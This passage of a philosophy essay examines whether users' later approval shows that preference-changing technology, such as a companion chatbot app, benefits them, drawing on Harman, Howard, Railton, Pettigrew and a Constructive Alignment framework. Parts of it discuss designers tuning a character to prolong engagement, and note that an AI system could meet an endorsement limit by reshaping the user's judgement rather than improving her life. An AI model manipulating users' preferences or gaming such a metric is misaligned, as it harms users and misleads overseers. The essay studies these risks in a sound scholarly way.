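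The theory can easily accommodate Burri's suggestion, but its weakness is that it can also accommodate almost any other view about Fernanda, and either verdict on Hanna, because the weights only have to add up to one. People who disagree about whether the app corrupted her preferences will disagree about w for the same reasons. The formula does at least make clear what each of them is committed to. On these scores, anyone who thinks that Hanna is better off with the app must give the user's preferences more than three eighths of the weight, and can be asked to justify doing so. Burri, who recommends the book in spite of her objection, doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

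### Putting two selves on one scale

The threshold of three eighths assumes that a point means the same to the user as it does to the never-user. If each of the never-user's points represents twice as much as one of the user's, putting both on the user's scale means doubling the never-user's scores, to 8 for life U and 14 for life N. Her preferences haven't changed, but the difference between the two lives is now 5w − 6(1 − w), or 11w − 6, so life U comes out ahead only if w is greater than 6/11, or about 0.55. With equal weights, life U goes from winning by 1 point to losing by half a point.

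Doubling the never-user's scores has the same effect on the ranking as counting her twice. Giving the two selves equal weight is therefore meaningless until we know how a point on one self's scale compares with a point on the other's. Researchers can't find this out by asking Hanna and the never-user to rank more lives, because doubling the never-user's scores wouldn't change the order in which she ranks them. Asking about gambles doesn't help either, because if she is indifferent between a life she scores 4 and an even chance of lives she scores 1 and 7, she will still be indifferent when those scores are doubled to 8, 2 and 14.

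Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the preferences of two different people. The difficulty remains when both sets of preferences belong to one person, because no version of Hanna ever has both sets at once. She may remember what she used to want, but only as someone who no longer wants it, and the user can't remember being the never-user.

Pettigrew's chapter on possible solutions includes the zero–one rule, which gives 0 to the outcome a self likes least, 1 to the outcome she likes most, and scores in between to the rest. If life U and life N are the only outcomes, the user scores them 1 and 0 and the never-user scores them 0 and 1, so life U has the higher weighted score if w is greater than a half. The rule treats both selves as caring equally about the choice, which is a mistake if the user can hardly imagine being without her character and the never-user only mildly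 prefers Thursdays with the altos.

The rule also makes the result depend on outcomes that nobody is considering. Suppose Hanna could have moved back to her parents' town. On the original scores, the user gives this a 3, the same as life N, and the never-user gives it a 0. The user's scores still run from 3 to 8, so she has life U at 1 and life N at 0. But the never-user's scores now run from 0 to 7, which puts life N at 1 and life U at 4/7. Her gap between the two lives has shrunk from 1 to 3/7, and life U wins if w is greater than 0.3. Adding a third life that neither of them wants has improved life U's position relative to life N.

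Another approach is to find a fixed interval, meaning a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both selves, perhaps the difference between an ordinary week and a week with a bad toothache. If the user scores the toothache week 1 point below the ordinary one, and the never-user scores it 2 points below, one can halve all the never-user's scores and compare the results. Two thermometers with unfamiliar scales can be compared in a similar way, by putting both in melting ice and then in boiling water. Using a thermometer doesn't change the temperature at which ice melts, but using the app may have changed how much Hanna minds a toothache. After a year of evenings with a sympathetic character, she may mind it less because she has someone to complain to, or more because she has got used to comfort. One has to assume that the app left her attitude to toothache unchanged, which her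 scores can't confirm.

Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, which is convincing when the difference is large. But Hanna's two lives score 8 and 7 when each is judged by the preferences she has in it, and it is hard to believe that everyday judgement could detect a one-point difference between lives that nobody can lead side by side.

Judging both lives by one set of preferences and looking for improvement sequences both avoid the problem, because neither method requires a common scale. But without a common scale, both methods have to ignore how strongly the different selves feel. Suppose the user would be miserable in life N, while the never-user would be almost as happy in life U as in her own. That seems to be a reason to favour life U, but one can't take it into account without saying how much a point is worth to each of them.

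## Whether being glad afterwards shows that a choice was good

Weighing one self's preferences against another's requires a common scale, and nobody has one. It would be simpler to ask Hanna whether she is glad she installed the app, and after a year with it, she is. People constantly judge their own choices this way, often sensibly, but Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) shows that this reasoning can go badly wrong.

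Being glad, in Harman's sense, is a preference and not a feeling. A person is glad she did something if, all things considered, she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. She can be glad in this sense that she went to the dentist.

### From an evening's work to a child

In the harmless case, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and reasonably concludes that she should work.

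Suppose a couple can choose a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would let their deaf baby, Stevie, follow speech. If they refuse it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friendships and character owe a good deal to his deafness. They will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different, so they will be glad they refused, and he probably will be too. They conclude that they should refuse the implant.

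A fourteen-year-old is thinking about having a baby. It would make her education and career much harder, but she knows that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now.

In the last case, someone considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. She is lazy, likes to challenge authority, and doesn't mind either trait. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value the change. Harman thinks it is also bad reasoning to conclude from this that she should join, though it sounds more respectable than the teenager's argument. This case is the closest to Hanna's situation, because the choice changes the standards by which the person later judges it.

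Harman sets aside a further case, in which a drug warps its taker's perception of the world. She makes choices that seriously harm her, but is happy with them and glad she took the drug. This case isn't puzzling, because her gladness is unreasonable and anyone who knew the drug's effects beforehand would ignore that gladness. The same goes for an explorer who comes home delighted because misleading evidence has convinced him that he made a discovery. Stevie's parents, by contrast, are neither deluded nor misinformed. A critic who thinks the app has made Hanna misjudge her life can treat her gladness like the drug taker's. It is harder to say what her gladness shows if she is thinking clearly.

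### The principle behind the reasoning

Harman suggests that people who reason this way may be relying on a principle she names Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person has good reason to expect that she will later have a certain preference, that it will be reasonable, and that by then she won't be worse informed or a worse judge of what matters. According to the principle, she should have that preference already. Someone who has decided on an option can then defend it in four steps:

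1. I will later prefer to have chosen this option, and that preference will be reasonable and not the result of misleading evidence.
2. If I can predict a preference of that kind, I should have it now (Reflection for Desires).
3. So I should now prefer to choose this option.
4. So I should choose it.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If a forecaster knows that by tomorrow, with more data, she will reasonably be 80 per cent sure of rain on Saturday, she should be 80 per cent sure today. She should defer to her later self as she would to an expert. Reflection for Desires applies the same idea to what a person wants.

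### Glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love him, and be glad she waited. The same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting, so it must be wrong in at least one case. Reflection for Desires doesn't help her choose, because she can predict what she will later prefer only once she knows what she is going to do, and it would then support whichever decision she had made.

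Hanna is in the same position. The user is glad she installed the app, and the never-user would be glad she hadn't.

Harman thinks a person can choose wrongly even if she will be glad either way, because it would still be unreasonable for an ordinary fourteen-year-old to conceive, and the girl is in a position to see that.

Asking which choice would leave her more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and a career and can only just manage. A fifth child would make her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child anyway, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad, as people are of a prudent decision. Mary would be more strongly glad of the worse choice, because her love for the child would be more intense than her satisfaction at having been prudent. So a company couldn't defend its app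 by pointing out that the user prefers her life with it by 5 points and the never-user prefers life without it by only 3.

### Why a preference can become reasonable later

The young mother's love for her son need not have warped her judgement. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still doesn't wish her son away, and Harman finds this entirely reasonable.

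Since she was fourteen, she has come to love her son, and this love makes it reasonable to prefer the life that has him in it. At fourteen she had no son to love, so she had no such reason to weigh against the costs of conceiving early. The preference is therefore reasonable now but wasn't then, even if she has learned nothing new about the costs. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false. The principle about beliefs may still be true, because beliefs are meant to be true, and whether it rains on Saturday doesn't depend on whom the forecaster has come to love.

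The young mother's choice was at least good for her son, who would not otherwise have existed, but Stevie would have existed either way. Harman therefore draws a stronger conclusion about his parents. If hearing would have been better for him and for everyone else, they reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. This conclusion depends on her claim that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, which many deaf people reject. Her case against Reflection for Desires doesn't depend on that claim, because the young mother's example is enough.

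*Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008), a blog post about Harman's argument, disputes that love can make it reasonable to prefer what is worse, on the ground that desire aims at the good. This would defend Reflection for Desires, which covers only reasonable preferences, but it implies that many devoted parents have unreasonable preferences. Even then, being glad afterwards wouldn't show that a choice was good, because these parents would still be glad of the worse outcome.

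It is less clear how far the diagnosis extends beyond love. Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that she may have refuted the principle only for preferences that come from loving someone. She replies that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too quick, since a restricted version might have support of its own. But Harman also argues that gladness can mislead because people often can't identify with who they would have been. A deaf adult may see nothing of herself in the hearing woman she might have become. Similarly, Hanna may find it somewhat hard to identify with the never-user, with her sheet music and Thursday rehearsals.

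Kieran Setiya's *Retrospection* (2016) points to another explanation, arguing that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. The young mother knows her son's laugh, but she knows only that there would have been something to love about the child she might have had later. Likewise, Hanna can remember a hundred conversations with her character, while the altos she might have befriended are just people she would probably have liked. If Setiya is right, it can be rational for her to care more about the life she knows in detail, even if the other would have been as good or better.

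### Affirming what one had no good reason to do

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion by analysing regret. In his *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he contrasts all-in regret, the preference that something in the past had gone differently, with affirmation, the preference that it had not. Nobody can have both attitudes to the same thing at once. Wallace argues that people affirm whatever they are deeply attached to, and that this commits them to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. The young mother can't regret her decision to conceive, because she is attached to her son and he wouldn't exist without it. But her inability to regret the decision doesn't justify it after the fact.

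Wallace argues against Bernard Williams, who imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family in Paris, goes to Tahiti and becomes a great artist. As Wallace reads him, Williams thought Gauguin's success justified his decision by making him unable to regret it. Wallace replies that success changed only the point of view from which Gauguin looks back; his family's complaint is the same as it was before he painted anything.

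Attachments can commit people to affirming even terrible events. In his *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace discusses a woman whose remote ancestors met while fleeing a famine. If she would not have existed without the famine, then on Wallace's account her husband's love for her commits him to affirming it. Yet hardly anyone would take his happy marriage as evidence that the famine was good.

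Critics doubt that love commits anyone to so much. The review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds surprisingly little defence of this step in the book. *Can We Intend the Past* objects that someone looking back isn't choosing between courses of history, so affirming the past is not like intending it. If the critics are right, the husband can love his wife and still wish there had been no famine, and loving what came of a decision is even weaker evidence that the decision was good.

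Wallace himself allows for more limited kinds of affirmation. A man can be glad he took his umbrella, given that it rained, without having any view on whether it should have rained. Similarly, Hanna may be glad she had her character, given that she spent her first winter in the city alone, and still wish she had met the altos in October and never needed him. She can also wish she had had both him and the altos, just as the young mother can wish she had had the same son ten years later. If a survey's only question were "Are you glad you had the app?", Hanna would give the same yes as a user who prefers the app to any number of friends.

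### When one person changes another

Hanna chose to install the app, but its designers chose many of the features that changed her. They might justify this by saying that she will thank them. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines this kind of justification, mainly where parents decide for their children. In its simplest version, I am allowed to do something to you if I can predict that you will be glad I did. Parents who insist on piano lessons often have something like this in mind. Gerald Dworkin called parental paternalism a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom.

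John Rawls was suspicious of such wagers. He imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another, after which the patient endorses both the new belief and the treatment. If she approves only because she had the treatment, her approval can't justify it. Howard agrees about approval that someone has simply implanted, but thinks Rawls dismisses too much. All values have causes. If a patient or a child develops values over time and can give reasons for them, the fact that somebody else's decision started the process doesn't discredit them.

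Howard's most striking case is an old clown from the Fratellini family who, according to the journalist A. J. Liebling, explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. The clown blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and said that people now disapproved of such things. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but also that a boy with broken legs would have fewer lives open to him. He therefore had no way to tell whether his son would really value the clown's walk or just make the best of it, like Elster's fox.

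Howard proposes comparing both possible lives. If the father leaves his son's legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and there is no similar reason to distrust his gladness, which counts in favour of leaving them alone. An action has stronger support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its not happening. Stevie would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, so his later attitudes don't settle whether he should have it, and his parents have to decide on other grounds. Unlike Harman, Howard doesn't assume that being deaf is worse.

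They also disagree about why gladness can mislead. Harman thinks it is usually good evidence, though attachment is one of the things that can defeat it. Howard thinks gladness about a single option is never enough, even when nobody changes. If Harman had been choosing between her paper and an evening with an old friend, she might have been glad either way. The film example works because we assume she would have regretted the film. Howard seems to be right about this, but comparing the two options doesn't remove Harman's worry. She leaves open whether people can also have reasonable aversions, which would lead them to regret a choice that was best. If they can, even being glad about one option and regretting the other could mislead.

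An app company is in a weaker position than a parent. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else, and a company can't set that question aside so easily. She also distinguishes being pleased with a result from endorsing the decision behind it. If a father gambles his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the daughter may be happy to have the money and still think he should not have gambled it. Hanna could similarly be fond of her character and object to the way the designers kept her talking to him.

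### What the later self knows

Defenders of later approval can reply that the user has learned from experience. When Hanna arrived, she could only guess what a year with a character would be like. Now she knows, so they can ask why her earlier guess should count for more than her present view.

Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) gives this reply some support. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, and they are all glad they opened it. They don't seem deluded, and their lives look more fulfilling than before. Someone who can't imagine what is in the box can still rationally open it based on their testimony. By the same reasoning, a woman who can't imagine being a mother can learn from mothers whether motherhood is worthwhile.

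However, the people in the example say that they are glad, and their lives also look better from the outside. Harman recommends asking people for their reasons as well. If a mother says that her life is better because otherwise she wouldn't have had her son, she may only be expressing her attachment to him. Her judgement is stronger evidence if she describes what she gained, what she lost and what she would probably have done instead.

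We can put the same question to Hanna. Suppose she says that without the app she would never have known her character. That is a reason for her to keep talking to him, but it gives someone who has never met him little reason to start. Suppose she says instead that she used to lie awake worrying, and that talking things over in the evening helped her sleep. She already wanted to sleep well before she had the app, so she has learned something that would have been useful to know a year earlier. If she says that she no longer minds not knowing anyone, she is reporting a change in what she wants. Her earlier self, who arrived hoping to make friends, might take that as a warning.

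This way of sorting her reasons is too strict for some good changes. A music student couldn't have explained to her earlier self what is good about string quartets, because she had to learn to hear it. Hanna, too, may have discovered something in these conversations that she can't put into words. Testimony from many people with different tastes would help show whether she has, especially if they also seemed to be doing well in ways that outsiders could check.

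But the never-user would have learned what it is like to sing with thirty other people every Thursday, which Hanna had only guessed at. Each of them knows only one of the two lives from experience, so neither is an expert on both. People who have tried both are better placed to compare them. Most of the Facebook users who left for a month, for example, said the break had been good for them. Even they had tried life without Facebook only as people who had just quit, and the disagreement between current and former colostomy patients shows that having lived both ways doesn't always settle which is better.

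### The user who would not stop and the never-user who would not start

A user may refuse to give up an app because she expects to be miserable for months after quitting, and still wish she had never started. So it matters whether researchers ask "Would you give it up?" or "Do you wish you had never begun?" Only the second question is about starting to use the app, which is the choice she made differently from someone who never used it.

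Suppose each of them answers the second question about her own choice. Most people who have never used an app have no opinion about it, so the never-user's answer has to be the one she would give if she understood what she had missed. (How much she would need to understand is a problem in itself.) There are four possible combinations:

| If she uses the app | If she never does | Example | What this suggests |
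|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Sorry | A nurse who kept oversleeping before early shifts until she installed an alarm | Start |
| Sorry | Glad | A user and a never-user who both prefer the choir | Don't start |
| Glad | Glad | Hanna | Nothing by itself |
| Sorry | Sorry | Someone who will long for whichever life she didn't choose | Nothing by itself |

In the second row, the app might still win an own-standard comparison if it made its user rate everything more highly, as in an earlier example. Howard's test would then favour the choir, which seems the better answer.

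Hanna's row is difficult because she would be glad whether or not she had installed the app, so her gladness doesn't show whether installing it was good or bad for her. The music student belongs in the same row, since without lessons she would have been glad of her free evenings. Products that give people a new taste will often belong there too, whether or not people are better off with the taste. As Howard says about Stevie, the decision then has to rest on something other than gladness, but this doesn't mean that the two options are equally good.

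Marek's app meets a want he already had and another he would not have had without it. He wanted the football results before he installed it, and without it he would still be asking colleagues for the scores and wishing for a quicker way. His gladness about the results is good evidence that the app has helped him. He is just as glad about the furniture clips, but he would never have missed them if he hadn't installed the app.

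## Endorsement under better conditions

People can be glad of almost anything they have got used to, so it may be better to ask what they would approve of after thinking it over properly. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement, and they disagree about what thinking properly involves. Some want the person to know all the facts about her life with the technology and the life she would have had without it. Others want her to consider how she came to have her preferences, or whether she wanted to be changed in that way.

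To try these tests on Hanna, suppose her app's designers tried several versions of the character she talks to and kept the one that users talked to longest. He is kind, remembers her day, and tends to break off a story at bedtime and finish it the next evening. Hanna has noticed that he does this with stories, but nobody has told her about the trials.

### Knowing both lives

Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation and reasoned without mistakes. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes this as a relation between two versions of one person, where something is good for the ordinary version if the idealised version wants her to desire it.

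The idealised Hanna therefore acts as an adviser. Her wishes for her own evenings don't matter, since she might want to spend them on mathematics the ordinary Hanna couldn't follow. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, a 1995 article critical of such accounts, grants that it is appealing to think a person's good depends on something in herself. If it didn't, we would have to explain why she should take any interest in it. A researcher's list of indicators has this problem. Railton's test would also correct Hanna's guess of 3 for a life she has never led.

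But Hanna and the never-user could know all the same facts and still disagree, so the test needs a single adviser who knows both lives and then prefers one. David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no such adviser. Applied to Hanna, his argument starts from the point that she can't learn what it is like to live a life by reading about it, so she has to live both.

If she goes through the two lives one after the other and remembers the first, the memory affects how she experiences the second. After a year with a character who always has time for her, she won't experience the choir as she would have if she had never used the technology. If she forgets the first life before starting the second, she can try each one fairly, but we end up with two judgments from two different people. Even if she got all her memories back at the end, we would still have to say which preferences she then uses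 to judge the two lives.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience supports the first step of this argument. An experience can transform someone epistemically, by teaching her what it is like, or personally, by changing her core preferences and goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people say smells of dead rats. A newcomer can't learn from their testimony what it tastes like or whether she will like it. Tasting durian probably won't change the rest of her life, but falling in love, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, can transform her in both ways. If a year with the character and a year in the choir are both transformative, Hanna can know each life fully only by becoming the person who leads it.

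Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of cultivated obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one.

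Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser existed, the ordinary person might have no reason to listen to her. To understand how tactless remarks hurt a person's friends, the adviser has to feel for them. If the person herself lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Hanna could likewise accept that a woman who had felt the thrill of singing with thirty people would choose the choir, but reply that she isn't that woman.

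Norlin answers that Rosati shows the ideal adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He adds that the objections apply only to *full* information, and that Rosati might accept an account on which a person knows all she is capable of knowing. Hanna could go to three rehearsals, read a fair account of how other users got on, and take a week to think. People can carry out this test, but the less Hanna learns about the other life, the more her answer depends on the preferences she brought with her, which are the ones in question.

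Another reply is that the two lives may be only roughly comparable. If some well-informed versions of Hanna would pick the app and others the choir, perhaps neither life is better for her. That may be true, but then the test gives her no answer in the kind of case it was meant for.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that preferences make things good should want to improve the preferences first. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check the battery. An objective list theorist can treat informed preferences as a better guide to what is good, but Railton thinks preferences make things good, so he needs another reason to correct them.

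The conditions for thinking well are also open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues point out that requiring calm, time and full information expresses a meta-preference that preferences formed this way should prevail. Some people feel they know what they want when they are excited or moved. Hanna, for example, might learn more about herself halfway through a chorus than in a week of careful thought.

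### Accepting how the preference came about

John Christman's test concerns the past. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
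3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational.

Colburn's account of covert influence depends on whether a person could keep a preference after learning what caused it, while Christman's depends on whether she would have resisted the process that formed it.

Suppose Hanna had known about the trials from the start. In the first week she might not have minded, since television serials also end on a cliffhanger. In the third month, when she turned down a colleague's invitation so she could hear how a story ended, she might have been alarmed. By the ninth month she was fond of the character and would have resisted very little. Hanna changed over the year as the preference developed, so the first condition can give a different result for each month.

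The second condition excludes hypnosis, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that theories of this type don't count endorsement given under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. Hanna's app doesn't prevent reflection. The character asks her every evening how she feels about her day, and she probably reflects more than she ever has. The condition therefore doesn't protect people whose reflection is steered rather than blocked.

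Christman's theory is also about autonomy rather than welfare. A man can knowingly acquire a taste for gambling and ruin himself, while a child whose parents trick him into liking vegetables is better off for it. A preference's history can affect how far we trust it as a guide to someone's good, but we can't determine from that history which of two lives goes better.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks when a person has to endorse a preference for it to count as her own. If she has to endorse it while she has it, an addict may count as autonomous. If she has to endorse it beforehand, many parents won't count as autonomous, because before they had children they didn't endorse the preferences that parenthood would give them. Pettigrew gives himself as an example, if he were to adopt a child.

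Telling people how they were influenced doesn't settle the matter either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, hold that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". On Pettigrew's reading, a nudge passes if the person, once she knows how it worked, is happy with both the influence and the decision. He takes his counterexample from recent work by Paul and Sunstein. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child when he is firmly against it. Some months later he loves the child, learns exactly what the government did, and is glad it did so. In Harman's cases people were glad of the result, but this man approves of the method too. Hanna might likewise approve of the trials of her character because they led to him.

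### Wanting to be changed

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike simpler agents, have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't. If he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire he disowns. Following Frankfurt, we might ask whether Hanna wanted to become someone who prefers her character to a choir.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this to software that chooses what to show people. If Marek enjoys the furniture clips but wishes he didn't, they are a guilty pleasure. If he likes that he enjoys them, they are what Ashton and Franklin call a righteous pleasure. His viewing figures would be the same in both cases.

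A person may not want to lose even a guilty pleasure, so Ashton and Franklin separate her view of her present preferences from her wishes about her future ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would be pleased if an app gradually got him to like them by showing him recipes. Preventing every such change would leave him with a dislike he doesn't want. People also have preferences about how their preferences are changed. Ashton and Franklin think influence can be manipulative even if the person knows about it and understands how it works.

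They propose that a system should ask for consent to preference change. Before recommending something, it would tell the user how this was likely to affect her tastes and ask if she was comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Marek might read that people who start on restoration clips usually watch forty minutes more a day by spring. To give this warning, a company would have to be able to predict the change and be willing to put users off.

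Hanna arrived hoping to make friends, so by her second-order preferences at the time, coming to need people less was unwelcome. But she is now rather pleased with the change. Pettigrew observes that second-order preferences often change together with first-order ones. For example, if he adopts a child, he will want to be a parent and will also want to be someone who wants that.

He also questions why the second-order preference should prevail. A man who is ashamed of enjoying sentimental songs could end the conflict by losing either the enjoyment or the shame, and he might be better off losing the shame. Franklin and colleagues similarly hold that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

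Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are at least more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender system could target and change a user's meta-preferences, and then change her preferences with her approval. They don't know how easy this would be.

### When the product shapes the judge

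Hanna's plausible answers to the three tests depend on when she gives them:

| Test | Hanna on arrival | Hanna after a year |
|---|---|---|
| What would she want if she knew both lives? | Probably the choir | The app |
| Does she accept how her preference came about? | No, once she hears about the trials | Yes, since they found her a character she likes |
| Did she want to be changed like this? | No, she hoped to make friends | Yes, she is glad to need people less |

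Critics of endorsement tests can turn this into a general objection, often called circularity:

1. A person who reflects on a preference judges it by her own standards.
2. A technology that changes her preferences may also change those standards.
3. If it does, she may approve of the new preference whether or not the change was good for her.

Therefore her approval is weak evidence that the change was good for her.

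Asking whether Hanna also approves of her standards doesn't help, because she has to judge them by further standards that the technology may have changed too. The objection implies that she might have approved anyway, not that she is wrong to approve.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an app makes 100 users better off and 100 worse off. If it leaves their standards alone, 90 of the first group and 20 of the second approve of how they have changed, so 82 per cent of those who approve are better off. If the app also shifts people's standards, the number who approve in the second group might rise to 80. Then only 53 per cent of those who approve are better off, barely more than the 50 per cent we would have guessed without asking. Disapproval is now more informative than approval, since 20 of the 30 people who still disapprove are worse off.

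These figures depend on the assumption that whether someone is better off is independent of what she thinks about it. Railton rejects that assumption, because he holds that what a person would want if she were fully informed determines her good. Against his view, the objection becomes that a company could make its product good for Hanna by changing what she would want if she were fully informed, without changing anything else about her life.

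Conversation with an AI system may affect the standards people bring to a decision. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's value priorities shifted sharply towards a personal focus while they talked with a language model. Earlier experiments that tried to change people's reported values, usually by openly naming or challenging particular values, had small to medium effects. The shift during these conversations soon receded, so it is not evidence of lasting change. The conversations also came with extra time and thought, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the exchange itself. Part of the shift might therefore have come from reflection, which would be a problem for anyone who wants people to reflect more before we trust their answers.

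### Asking earlier, asking others or waiting

*Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring people's values before the conversation, independently of it, or again later. Philosophers who want to defend endorsement have much the same options.

Someone could require that a person approve of a change both before and after it. Hanna's change fails this test because she would have objected to it on arrival. But Pettigrew's case of becoming a parent fails too, and so does any education that gives people tastes they couldn't have wanted beforehand. Carroll and colleagues define a still stricter rule, unambiguous desirability, which requires an outcome to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have.

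It seems more promising to ask whether the earlier person would have agreed to the method, without telling her the result. A new music student can agree to let a teacher widen her taste without knowing that she will end up loving string quartets. Hanna might have agreed to an app that made her braver with strangers, even if she couldn't foresee whom she would meet. She would probably have refused one that its designers had tuned to keep her talking. This version allows for transformative experiences, since nobody has to imagine the new life in advance. It still relies on the earlier person's standards, which also have causes, and it can't be applied to someone who has confided in a chatbot since she was eleven.

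Acting on the earlier person's view also raises what Pettigrew calls the binding problem, for which he offers no solution. Suppose Hanna sets the app to lock after half an hour and can't undo this. She is making a decision about her own life if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each successive self, the newly arrived Hanna has taken an option away from a later one who wants it.

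Another possibility is to consult independent advisers. Hanna's sister doesn't use the app and may notice things that Hanna doesn't, such as that Hanna has stopped asking about other people. But the sister has her own preferences, and perhaps she just misses the phone calls. Rosati's question about why the person should listen also applies to her. Several advisers with different outlooks would be more persuasive if they agreed. They also have to be independent of the technology, which gets harder once most people Hanna knows have characters too. Consulting a different chatbot may not help. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites earlier work in which people's confidence stayed aligned with an AI adviser's when they later decided without it.

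Hanna could also stop using the app and think again later. A few days might be enough to undo a single conversation's effect on her priorities, but not the effect of a year of use. In the first weeks she would miss her character, which would bias her judgement in the app's favour. After several months she might have talked herself into believing that she never needed him. Researchers could ask her every week until her answers settled. If she still approved after half a year without the app, habit and the fear of losing him would be poor explanations. But she would be judging as someone who had spent a year with him, not as the never-user.

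These replies fail in different circumstances, so agreement among them counts for more than any one alone. If Hanna had accepted the method when she first arrived, her sister thought she was flourishing, and Hanna still approved after six months away, it would be hard to attribute all three to the app's influence. If they disagree, none clearly overrides the others, and we must again decide how much weight to give each of Hanna's selves.

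### Scoring a life from where it ends

Kanwal and Tran build endorsement into a mathematical framework for AI systems that change people's preferences, which they call Constructive Alignment. They represent a person's preferences at time t as θ<sub>t</sub>, and a whole course of events as τ. The system should improve the person's well-being within several limits. One of these, reflective endorsement, is

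D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>.

Here D<sub>refl</sub> is the person's dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by the preferences θ<sub>T</sub> she has at the end. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. ε<sub>refl</sub> is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D<sub>refl</sub>. A simple measure is the number of points by which the best alternative beats the actual life, or 0 if nothing beats it. By Hanna's final preferences, life with the app scores 8 and life without it scores 3, so her dissatisfaction is 0. By the never-user's preferences, life with the app scores 4 and life without it scores 7, so Hanna's dissatisfaction would be 3. If the limit is 1, the app passes by Hanna's final preferences, which the framework uses, and would fail by the never-user's.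 The never-user's own life also passes, since she prefers it to life with the app.

On its own, this limit doesn't avoid the circularity. The system's actions affect θ<sub>T</sub>, so the system can satisfy the limit by changing how the user judges their life instead of improving it. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That would stop a system from exploiting a passing mood, but it wouldn't help with a lasting change in how the user judges.

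Besides endorsement, they require inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. This might protect Hanna in her third month, when she wants to stay in and also wants friends. But if she resolves the conflict by ceasing to want friends, she meets this requirement too. They also bar the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate, but that doesn't protect her if she knows the facts and has changed what she cares about.

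Bounded influence is more relevant because a person's approval of a system means more if the system can't change her preferences much. It limits how far the preferences she is expected to have with the system can be from those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The designers cap both this distance at each moment and its total over time.

The cap again requires choosing a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they admit that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone already addicted or facing discrimination. The cap also doesn't distinguish a good music teacher from a manipulative app if both change people by the same amount. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it can miss large changes. Suppose Hanna's wish for company would be 5 out of 10 without the app, and the app is equally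 likely to lower it to 1 or raise it to 9. The expected value is still 5, so the measured influence is zero.

The last limit, empowerment, depends least on Hanna's approval. When the system can't determine what she really wants, it should favour actions that keep her options open, including her ability to develop other preferences. An app designed on this principle might encourage her to accept a few invitations so that she stays in practice at meeting strangers. Somebody still has to decide which options are worth keeping. Kanwal and Tran present the whole framework as a sketch and haven't tested it on users. They leave later researchers to choose the measures, limits and baseline.

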